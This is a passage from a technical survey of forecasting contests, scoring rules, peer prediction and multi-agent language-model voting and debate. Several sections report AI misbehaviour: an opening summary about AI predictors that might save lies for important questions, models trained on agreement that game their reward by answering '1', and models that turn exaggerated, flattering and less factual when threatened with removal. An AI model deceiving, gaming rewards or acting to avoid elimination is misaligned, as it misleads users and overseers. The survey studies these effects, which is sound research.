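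*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* traces the motive to mislead to unintended goals that AI systems acquire in training, partly by imitating humans. It argues for a predictor with no stake in the outcome, which would have no reason to save a lie for an important question. However, its developers could not use its past predictions alone to confirm that it had no stake, because a predictor waiting to lie could have made the same ones.

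## Contests that reward only the top forecaster

The selection rules in earlier sections change a participant's influence gradually, according to her payoff. Many contests and leaderboards total each forecaster's scores and give the whole prize to the top scorer. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes her expected score by reporting honestly. But when only first place wins a prize, she wants the highest chance of finishing first, which can require reporting something other than what she believes.

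### One question, ten questions and 32 rivals

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 100%. The honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while the exaggerator's is 0.40. But whenever the event happens, the exaggerator's penalty is zero and the honest forecaster's is 0.16, so the exaggerator wins a one-question contest 60% of the time.

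More questions help the honest forecaster. Over ten independent questions of this kind, if k of the events happen, her total penalty is 3.6 − 0.2k and the exaggerator's is 10 − k. The exaggerator wins only if at least nine events happen, which has about a 5% chance. The two tie if eight happen, which has a 12% chance, and the honest forecaster wins the remaining 83% of contests.

Adding rivals lowers the honest forecaster's chance of winning. Suppose there are five questions and 32 rivals, each of whom predicts a different pattern of yes and no with complete certainty. Only 2⁵ = 32 patterns exist, so one rival always gets everything right, and the honest forecaster never wins. Her penalty never exceeds 1.8, though, and only six rivals make fewer than two mistakes, so she always finishes in the top seven. An organiser who keeps the best seven forecasters will therefore always keep her.

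In a longer contest, it takes far more rivals for one to be likely to beat her by luck. If six of ten events happen, her penalty is 2.4, so a rival who answers by tossing a coin beats her by making two mistakes or fewer, which has a 5.5% chance. With 32 such rivals, at least one beats her about 83% of the time. If 60 of 100 events happen, her penalty is 24, and a coin-tosser's chance of beating her is about 1 in 36 million.

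### Exaggerating to win

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who receive a proper score but also care about beating a rival, and showed that they should typically exaggerate their forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance to 80%.

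Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that calibrated forecasters who exaggerate will look overconfident to anyone who takes their reports at face value. An organiser who understands the incentive to exaggerate can partly correct for this by adjusting the reports.

Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. In that model, forecasters have both shared and private information. Averaging their honest forecasts gives the shared information too much weight, and competition for first place can help correct this by encouraging exaggeration. Witkowski and colleagues reply that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages in practice and can use honest reports.

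At least one winner has described choosing his forecasts to achieve a high rank. In 2017, Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran one on the results of a college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which earned prizes.

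Misreporting can help a forecaster win even when there are many questions, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. A forecaster who is far ahead can gain by moving her reports towards those of her rivals, as a football team in the lead may slow the game down. This lowers her expected score but makes it less likely that a rival will overtake her.

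For example, suppose an informed forecaster knows that each of 32 events has a 90% chance of happening, while her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If she reports 90%, she loses the contest when 10 or more events fail to happen. If she reports 70%, halfway between her belief and their forecast, she loses only when 13 or more fail to happen. Monroe and colleagues show that the halfway report is better for her than any report close to her beliefs, and that this also holds for larger numbers of events.

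However, she gains very little from hedging. It lowers her chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000, so an honest leader would still almost always keep her place. Monroe and colleagues also found a case where two contestants stay close to honest. This requires that both think they can win and are sufficiently unsure about each other's quality and about the outcomes.

### Honest forecasters who lose by chance

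Accurate forecasters can lose even if nobody exaggerates on purpose. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 300 forecasters and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each forecaster missed the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random on each question. This amount ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points across forecasters. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecasters never won.

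In simulated head-to-head contests, a perfect forecaster beat one with errors of 10 points 87% of the time. But the best few forecasters made nearly identical predictions and got nearly identical scores, so together they had little more chance of winning than one person. Less accurate forecasters' scores were worse on average but more spread out, and one of them was usually very lucky.

If each of 100 events has a 50% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster's total Brier penalty is always exactly 25. A forecaster who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected penalty of 26 but still beats the perfect forecaster about 14% of the time. If 20 such forecasters make independent errors, at least one of them beats her about 95% of the time.

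The same effect can occur on leaderboards of AI models. A developer could enter 20 variants of a mediocre model and publicise only the one that scores best. The advantage would probably be smaller than in this calculation, because variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Aldous is similarly cautious about his own simulation because its forecasters make independent errors, whereas real ones read the same evidence and often err in the same direction. The paradox also weakens when nobody is very accurate. When errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, more accurate forecasters were again more likely to win, though the very best won less often than one might expect.

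The best-known real contest suggests that selection by rank can find skill. The Good Judgment Project, which won a large geopolitical forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies, called the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit the project's success in beating the simple average of the crowd partly to putting these people in elite teams. Mellers and others reported in 2015, in a passage that Aldous quotes, that superforecasters stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions two years in a row. If they had only been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average.

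The project chose many people instead of one winner, which reduces the role of luck. It also put them in teams with other strong forecasters, which may have improved their later results, so their continued accuracy does not measure how much of their original lead was skill.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues looked for a contest in which reporting honestly always gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report. They proved that every such contest must use randomness. If there is one yes-or-no question and a forecaster's rivals have fixed reports, then without randomness each report she could make wins always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it does not. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of these numbers could report another without reducing her chances.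 The same argument works for any number of questions, since the number of outcomes is still finite.

They therefore proposed a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. A forecaster's score on a question is 1 minus her Brier penalty, and there are n forecasters. The organiser then takes three steps:

1. On each question, give every forecaster a chance of 1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others).
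2. Draw one forecaster using these chances and award her a point.
3. After the last question, give the prize to whoever has the most points, breaking ties at random.

The first step adapts a payment rule from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. The forecasters' chances of winning a point always add up to one, and each forecaster's chance depends on her own score and the others' average score. She cannot influence that average, so her chance rises linearly with her own score. Because the score is proper, she has the best chance of winning the point if she reports honestly.

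In the earlier example with a 60% chance, the honest forecaster has a 42% chance of getting the point if the event happens and an 82% chance if it does not. Her overall chance is 0.6 × 42% + 0.4 × 82% = 58%, compared with 40% in the ordinary contest. If the exaggerator shares her belief, saying 100% instead of 60% lowers his chance from 50% to 42%.

A simpler lottery would set each forecaster's chance of winning to her score divided by the total, but Witkowski and colleagues show that this can reward misreporting. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and her only rival says 100%. If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero and she wins for certain, whether she said 50% or 80%, so she cares mainly about her score if it does happen. Reporting 80% instead of 50% raises her overall chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

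The lottery removes the reason to exaggerate but adds luck. Over the ten questions from earlier, the honest forecaster wins about 69% of lotteries against an opponent who always says 100%, compared with 89% of ordinary contests, counting each tie as half a win. Her advantage grows with the number of questions, and Witkowski and colleagues prove that the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% if the questions are independent.

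If the outcomes of the questions are not independent, forecasters may again have reason to misreport. For that case, Witkowski and colleagues propose a version in which the organiser picks one question at random and awards the prize by a lottery based on that question alone. Honest reporting is then always best, but no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n in a contest with n forecasters. With 100 forecasters, even a perfect one would win at most 2% of the time.

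In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021), Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues studied how many questions the point lottery needs. With n forecasters, even a perfect one has only a 2/n chance of winning each point, about twice the chance of a very poor one. If there are few questions, one of the many very poor forecasters is likely to collect more points than the perfect one by luck. The number of questions needed therefore grows roughly as n log n, much lower than the earlier estimate of n² log n.

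Frongillo and colleagues also proposed a lottery that needs fewer questions. The organiser adds up each forecaster's scores and picks a winner with probability proportional to e^(η × total score), where η is a small constant. This is the multiplicative-weights algorithm from earlier sections, applied once at the end. Because η is small, a forecaster's chance of winning is almost a straight-line function of her score on any one question. The lottery does not make exact honesty optimal, but they proved that any report more than 4η from her belief is worse for her than some other report, whatever her rivals do.

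Their formulas give the following numbers of questions. Each is enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that the winner's mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's:

| Rule | 100 forecasters | 10,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Multiplicative-weights lottery | 166,000 | 258,000 |
| Point lottery, 2021 estimate | 444,000 | 68 million |
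| Point lottery, earlier estimate | 18 million | 272 billion |

Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour increases the number of questions needed by no more than a constant factor, but that factor is about 100 in this table. The guarantee is also loose. If the best forecaster is perfect, a winner who is off by 30 percentage points on every question still satisfies it, because 0.3² is 0.09. Requiring an error below 10 points would multiply the number of questions by 100. These are worst-case figures, and a real contest might need far fewer questions, but most contests have only a few hundred.

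Organisers may also dislike deciding a prize by lottery. *WOMAC* (2025) argues that it matters in practice that a contest picks the same winner whenever it receives the same predictions, but no contest with that property can make honest reporting strictly best.

### Experts who compete for future weight

Some forecasters compete for influence over later predictions rather than for a prize. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) give the example of pollsters whose public ratings depend on their past accuracy. They study algorithms that multiply an expert's weight by 1 − η × loss after every round, and assume that each expert wants the highest expected weight.

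If the loss is the plain distance between report and outcome, this rule encourages experts to exaggerate. An expert who thinks an outcome has a 49% chance does best by reporting 0%. If a second expert believes and reports 100%, their beliefs average about 75%, but their reports average 50%, so the algorithm can't determine from the reports which outcome they jointly favour. With honest experts, the standard algorithm that always picks one outcome loses at most about twice as much as the best expert in the long run. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that with selfish experts it can lose four times as much as the best expert's true beliefs would have. Replacing the distance with a proper score makes honest reporting optimal and lowers the maximum loss to about 3.4 times the best expert's.

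They also proved that, under mild conditions, no algorithm of this kind can bring its average regret to zero when experts are selfish and the algorithm's own loss is the distance between forecast and outcome. This problem does not arise in their model with the Brier penalty, because the usual update already rewards honest reports.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) object in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling every expert's weight makes nobody more influential. The algorithm divides each weight by the total to get these shares, which causes the same problem as dividing scores by their total in a lottery.

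For example, suppose there are ten experts with equal weights and η is one half. Nine of them report 0%, and the tenth believes 50%. If the event happens, the other nine lose half their weight, so each unit of weight she keeps gives her a larger share of the total. She maximises her expected share by reporting about 62%, though this gives her only 12.7%, compared with 12.6% for reporting 50%. If η is 0.1, her best report is about 52%. Replicator dynamics also divides by the average payoff, so it can reward slightly dishonest reports even when the payoff is a proper score.

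Freeman and colleagues remove the incentive by subtracting the average loss instead of dividing by the total:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)),

where the average is weighted by the old shares. The new shares add up to one automatically. An expert's new share falls in a straight line as her own loss rises, so under a proper score she maximises its expected value by reporting honestly. With K experts and a suitable η, the algorithm's regret after T rounds is at most 2√(T ln K).

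They tested the rule on forecasts of American football games from a contest on the website FiveThirtyEight. More than 15,000 people entered in the 2018–19 season, but only 302 predicted all 267 games. On random groups of these 302, the new rule performed almost identically to the multiplicative update it modifies. For ten experts and 267 games, the theoretical limit on regret is about 50, which would be a poor result, since someone who always says 50% has a total penalty of only 67. The actual regret was much lower. But both rules received the same reports, which people had made while competing on a public leaderboard, so the test does not show whether the new rule would make anyone more honest.

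The honesty guarantee covers only experts who care solely about their share in the next round. An expert who looks further ahead may still gain by misreporting, although Freeman and colleagues found only negligible gains in their examples. They also tried an algorithm based on the point lottery, which makes honesty optimal for experts who look ahead, but it predicted less accurately on the football data, especially with many experts.

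Frongillo and colleagues showed that the ordinary multiplicative-weights algorithm leads such experts to report nearly honestly if η is small enough. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, their choice of η keeps each expert's sensible reports within about 3 percentage points of that expert's beliefs. The proof assumes that experts never change their beliefs after seeing what others report.

Keeping experts honest increases regret more when the organiser can consult only one expert per round and never sees what the others would have said. In this setting, algorithms that ignore incentives can keep regret close to √T over T rounds. Freeman and colleagues' honest version has regret of order T^(2/3), and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) notes that no choice of that version's settings can improve on this in the worst case. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of roughly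 10,000 instead of 1,000.

An organiser who wants to consult several experts can treat every possible team as a single expert and apply the same update to the teams. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) shows that this preserves the incentive to report honestly. But 100 experts form about 75 million teams of five, so the simplest version of the method quickly becomes impractical.

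## Ensembles: voting, discussion and pay for agreement

Markets and forecasting contests can reward accuracy only once somebody knows the outcome. When nobody can check the answer, a common alternative is to ask several people or models and take the most common answer. A majority vote gives every member the same influence regardless of past accuracy, so accurate voters always survive but never gain influence over the others.

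### Majority votes and shared mistakes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. If 11 voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98%. Majority voting lowers accuracy when voters are wrong more often than right, so if the 11 voters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

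An accurate minority has little influence under this rule. Suppose one of the 11 voters is an expert who is right 95% of the time, while the other ten are still right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 82% of the time, so the group would do better to ask the expert alone. By Bayes' rule, her vote should count about 7.3 times as much as anyone else's, so the group would overrule her only if at least nine of the other ten disagreed with her. This weighting raises the group's accuracy to 95%, but the organiser has to know how accurate each voter is.

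Shared mistakes do more damage. If each vote has variance v, the average of N independent votes has variance v/N. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Correlated voters are therefore about as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits this correction to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). With r = 0.1, 11 voters count as 5.5 independent voters, and adding more can never raise that number above 10. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about the variance, which never falls below vr however many agents vote.

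Votes from copies of one model are correlated because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 60% of questions and a 15% chance on the other 40%, so its average accuracy is 60%. If 11 copies vote, the majority is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so its accuracy is also about 60%. On each hard question, one or two copies typically have the right answer, and the others outvote them. Adding more copies would make the majority even more likely to be wrong on the hard questions.

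Voting can work even when most voters are wrong, if their wrong answers differ. If 30% of the votes go to the right answer and the rest scatter over dozens of others, the right answer wins. But different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

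Models that grade other models' work have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that no way of weighting the votes could raise that to three. An organiser can limit the harm by changing how many votes a decision needs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks where a committee accepts or rejects cases. Li and Hai reduced the expected loss by 15.7% compared with a simple majority by setting the approval threshold according to how serious mistakes were and how strongly they were correlated.

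### Ten copies in a market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a betting market. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, traded on which of two answers to a question was correct. Each trial used 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Each copy started with $100 and kept its winnings from one question to the next, so accurate traders could gain influence.

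The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy alone scored 70.2%. The difference is within the margin of error, but the market did not improve on its members. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether the market had 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies. Moving wealth to the better forecasters cannot help much when all the forecasters make the same mistakes.

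Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people or a scoring model prefer. Between the versions of Tulu 3 from before and after this step, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, but by the formula above, ten copies of it went from 1.9 effective forecasters to 1.3, so the group gained less from having ten copies.

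A third pair of models showed a bigger increase in correlation, from 0.18 to 0.64. But the earlier version in that pair answered only 54% of questions correctly, close to guessing, and random guesses are uncorrelated. TruthfulQA may also inflate the correlations, since models can pick up the same misconceptions from the same text.

Across four model families, errors were less correlated between different models (0.40 on average) than between copies of the same model (0.68). Mixing Llama and Qwen2.5 raised the number of effective forecasters from 1.4 to about 2.3. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, also reduced the correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44. A market of these copies scored 73.2%, against 70.4% for identical copies, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

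### What discussion adds to a vote

In a group discussion, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds before a final vote. Researchers often call this multi-agent debate, though it doesn't need opposing sides or a judge who picks a winner. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) traces the method to Du and colleagues (2023), who reported that it made models' answers more factual and better reasoned.

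Much of that benefit may come from the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two on seven benchmarks with five copies of a model:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine forms of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Discussion sometimes made answers much less accurate. On arithmetic questions, five copies of Qwen scored 99% by voting without discussion, but only 67% after five rounds in which each copy read all the others' answers. Discussion did slightly better than voting on some benchmarks, including medical questions.

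Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so the agent answers correctly with probability 60%. The agent then hears an answer from a peer with the same belief and adds a ball for that answer. Its new probability of being right is 4/6 if the peer was right and 3/6 if not, which averages 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 60%. The agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, like the inverse wealth share of an accurate trader, so discussion does not change it on average.

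Discussion can make a group's final vote less accurate, because agents who have listened to one another no longer make independent errors. Eleven independent voters who are each right 60% of the time have a 75% chance of a correct majority. If they first talked until they all agreed, and their average accuracy stayed at 60%, the majority would be right only 60% of the time.

The theorem assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any correct answer they reached, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. That method requires someone who already knows the answers. A practical substitute, in which agents keep answers that match the majority, scored at most 76.3%, about the same as voting without discussion. It also doesn't protect correct answers held by a minority.

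### Conformity and the correct minority

People often give way to a majority they know to be wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, when everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Language models conform too, and their public answers may hide what they would otherwise say. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that after models yielded to a unanimous majority, their internal activity still represented the premise behind their original answer.

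Agents sometimes conform because their instructions tell them to. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave 80% of the agents in each group a private objection to a policy and prompted them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Conformity rates were 55% to 65% in groups of 10 to 40.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win over the rest. In their model an agent who disagrees with the visible majority hides its opinion with probability c. If it does, it comes to believe the majority's answer with probability a. If it speaks up instead, the disagreement makes it and others reconsider. Reconsidering can lead to the right answer or the wrong one, and γ measures the net movement towards the right one. When nearly everyone is wrong, the correct minority grows if

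(1 − c)γ > ca,

which means that the rate of hiding has to be below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

For example, if γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, then c* is about 55%. If 40% of dissenters hide their opinion, correction (0.36) exceeds conversion (0.20) and the minority grows. If 70% hide it, conversion (0.35) exceeds correction (0.18) and the minority dies out. If agents never come to believe what they say to fit in (a = 0), a correct minority can recover at any rate of hiding below 100%.

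Mansuri and colleagues tested this on nine language models, using puzzles with clues divided among the agents. To measure hiding, they compared each agent's public answer with its answer to a separate query that promised privacy. The further a group's rate of hiding was above c*, the less the group gained from discussion. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hiding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. When the experimenters forced every dissenter to state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. The pattern also held on two of three other benchmarks.

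Models that reason before answering hid their opinions less, but their groups were still above the threshold. Their private answers tended to move to the majority's side along with their public ones, which lowers c*. They also mostly shared evidence for the answer they already favoured. Turning their reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. An agent can therefore be honest in every round and still fail to preserve an accurate minority opinion, because it no longer holds that opinion. However, the private query is an imperfect measure of belief, since a model may answer differently because of the framing alone.

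### When groups tip towards the truth

Discussion looks better in other experiments. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 groups of language models, mostly with 32 members, that exchanged messages for eight rounds. On mathematics questions with two possible answers, wrong majorities switched to the right answer more often than right majorities switched to the wrong one. They fitted a model of social influence to the data and concluded that agents with the right answer influenced the others more strongly.

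Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, reanalysed those data and explained them differently. In all four language models, a message for the right answer had about the same effect as one for the wrong answer. The drift came from the answer each agent already favoured before it read any messages. On this account, groups improved at mathematics because their members already favoured the right answers, which they will not do on every subject.

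Fukushima then ran 1,414 discussions about climate claims among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing how many agents started on the correct side. Measurements of single agents had suggested that no group would end in a wrong consensus if each agent read, on average, fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31 agents. This prediction failed. Even when 75% of the agents started with the correct answer, the correct side won only 28% to 45% of the time.

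The main cause was the wording of the claims. This model tends to affirm claims, and the four in the experiment were false, so the correct side had to deny them. When Fukushima rewrote them so that affirming was correct, the groups finished with 98% to 100% of agents on the correct side, compared with 0% to 43% before. On three claims that were true as written, groups moved to the correct side even when only 12.5% of agents started there.

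The bias is not universal. A second small model, Qwen3 8B, did not simply affirm claims. In its groups, the correct side usually won if its starting share was above a tipping point and usually lost if it was below. Measurements of single agents predicted the outcome type in 15 of 16 conditions. Fukushima detected no general bias towards affirming in single-agent tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but did not run group discussions with that model.

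### Dishonest and threatened participants

Discussion exposes a group to participants who argue for falsehoods. Begin and colleagues told some of their ten agents to identify the true answer and then bet or argue against it. They compared the market with a group discussion at several ratios:

| Honest agents | Dishonest agents | Market | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
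| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Discussion was more accurate with up to five dishonest agents, and the market was more accurate with eight or nine. In the market, each purchase of an answer raises its price, so pushing the price higher gets more and more expensive. In the discussion, agents can repeat an argument for free, and false arguments spread faster than the honest agents could correct them.

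The dishonest agents were probably not very good at lying. A lone model answers 70% of these questions correctly, so nine agents who reliably voted against their own answers should have brought a vote's accuracy down to around 30%. Each figure also comes from only three to five trials of a small model on one benchmark. The margins of error are wide, up to 11 percentage points for the discussion with eight dishonest agents.

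Competition can also change how agents behave without any instruction to lie. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), Ma, Ma and colleagues told participants that only one of them could win and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". The participants were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, four leading models of mid-2025. Another model rated their answers for exaggeration, aggression, flattery and inflammatory language. On persuasive essays, the score for these behaviours rose from 0.27 in an ordinary discussion to 1.18 under threat. Factual accuracy, measured by another automated check, fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

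The effect was smaller where a definite answer existed. On difficult search questions, accuracy fell from 24% to 20%, and a group of ten models scored 23% under the same threat. Adding an impartial judge to comment on each round reduced the competitive behaviour and made the essays more factual, but accuracy on the search questions fell further, to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the group converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches require. The pressure came from the wording of the prompt, so the experiment measures how models respond to a threat of elimination, not which models would remain after actual elimination.

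### Why an accurate dissenter loses when agreement pays

Some systems go beyond voting and pay participants for matching one another. Suppose students grade each other's essays, and a course website pays each student $1 if her grade matches another student's grade for the same essay. Half the essays are good and half are weak. A careful student passes a good essay 90% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time.

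If she thinks an essay should fail, there is an 80% chance that it is weak, but only a 34% chance that the other reader will also fail it, because readers are generous even to weak essays. She therefore expects to earn 34 cents for an honest "fail" and 66 cents for a dishonest "pass". A reader who passes every essay unread earns more on average than one who reads carefully and reports honestly.

One way to correct this is to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed comparing how often two readers agree on the same essay with how often their grades for different essays agree. Two readers who pass everything always agree on the same essay, but they also agree on different ones, so they earn nothing. The expected payments, in dollars, are:

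| Payment rule | Reader's strategy | Other reader is honest | Other reader always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | Honest | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Plain agreement | Always pass | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Agreement minus chance | Honest | 0.045 | 0 |
| Agreement minus chance | Always pass | 0 | 0 |

Under plain agreement, a reader who passes everything earns more than an honest one, whatever the other reader does. Suppose readers copy successful strategies according to replicator dynamics and 90% are honest at first. The honest share then falls to 88.7% after one round and eventually to zero. Under the corrected rule, honest readers earn more as long as there are other honest readers to match, so their share grows.

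### Peer prediction and its dynamics

Rules like the corrected one belong to a field called peer prediction, which tries to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. An early rule by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) treats each report as a forecast of another person's report. In the essay example, the website would treat "fail" as a 34% forecast that the other reader also says "fail", and "pass" as a 22% forecast, and pay the log score. If the other reader is honest, a reader who thinks an essay should fail expects −0.641 for saying "fail" and −0.679 for saying "pass", so honesty is best. But if everyone passes everything, each reader earns −0.248, which is more than the average of −0.555 when everyone is honest.

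Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, asked which of these outcomes a population would reach if people gradually switched to better-paid strategies. The probabilities in the essay example come from one of their test cases. Under plain agreement and the 2005 rule, populations often ended with everyone giving the same report regardless of the task, even when most people started out honest. A 2009 rule had removed the simplest of these uninformative equilibria in theory, but populations still settled very close to them.

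With two possible grades, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule led to honesty from every starting mix examined. With more grades, a direct extension of the rule can pay more for misreporting than for honesty. For example, readers who often confuse a 0 with a 1 can agree more often by reporting both as 0. A version called correlated agreement avoids this problem by also rewarding pairs of different grades that tend to occur together.

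Shnayder and colleagues then estimated realistic probabilities from 325,523 peer assessments in 17 online courses. For each of 104 questions, they started the population at 100 random mixtures of strategies and counted how often it became entirely honest. Correlated agreement was among the most robust rules. Another rule, which compares a report's popularity on one task with its popularity across all tasks, did equally well with unlimited graders per essay but worse with three.

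These simulations leave out some threats. If reading an essay takes effort, the 4.5-cent advantage of honesty in the table may be too small to make up for it, though the website could multiply all the payments. Readers could also agree on something that is easier to judge than quality. Suppose half of the essays are neatly written and everyone passes only those. Two readers' grades then always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones, so the corrected rule pays each reader 50 cents, 11 times what careful reading earns. If neatness had no connection with quality, a single reader who judged neatness among honest readers would earn nothing, but so would a single honest reader once everyone else judged neatness.

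Experiments with people have produced mixed results. Shnayder and colleagues cite one in which online workers learned to coordinate on uninformative answers and another in which they did not seem to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) argues that designers should look for equilibria to which a population returns after a small disturbance, since otherwise a slight error could drive it away from honesty. A rule can also encourage honesty in general but reward individuals unfairly. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021), Burrell and Schoenebeck found in simulations and real data that most existing rules did poorly at rewarding better graders more highly. If those rewards determined future influence, selection for accuracy would be weak.

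*Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds* (Riley, 2015) discusses how predictions about other people's answers can also help a group recognise a correct minority. Suppose 60% of people believe a common misconception and expect 90% to agree with them. The other 40% know the right answer but also know that the mistake is common, and expect 70% to make it. On average, people predict that 82% will give the wrong answer, but only 60% do. A rule that chooses whichever answer is more popular than predicted would therefore choose the right one.

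### Language models trained on agreement

Developers can use agreement as a training reward when they have no answer key. They sample many answers to a question from one model, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the samples that match it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this makes the probability of the model's most likely answer converge to 1, whether or not that answer is true.

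A small initial lead can be enough for a wrong answer to win. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If replicator dynamics rewarded each answer according to how often it matched another sample, the ratio of their shares would square every round, and the wrong answer would have about 98% of the total after five rounds. A right answer with the same lead would win just as quickly, so the method can help on questions that a model usually gets right.

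*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that such training may improve a model at first and then make it collapse. In an experiment in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to answer "1" to almost every question. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to nearly 2, while its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%, the share of questions whose answer was 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse on competition mathematics, where the model's answers were mostly wrong from the start. Harder questions carry more risk because the most common answer is wrong much more often on them, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found. When the most common answer is wrong, correct samples receive no reward and become rarer.

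Peer prediction is a less crude way to reward answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used a small model, called the expert, to score the answers of larger ones. The expert estimates the probability of participant B's answer before and after reading participant A's, and A's score is the increase in log probability. A knowledgeable answer can score well even if B's answer differs, because knowing the solution to a tricky problem often makes it easier to guess where others will go wrong.

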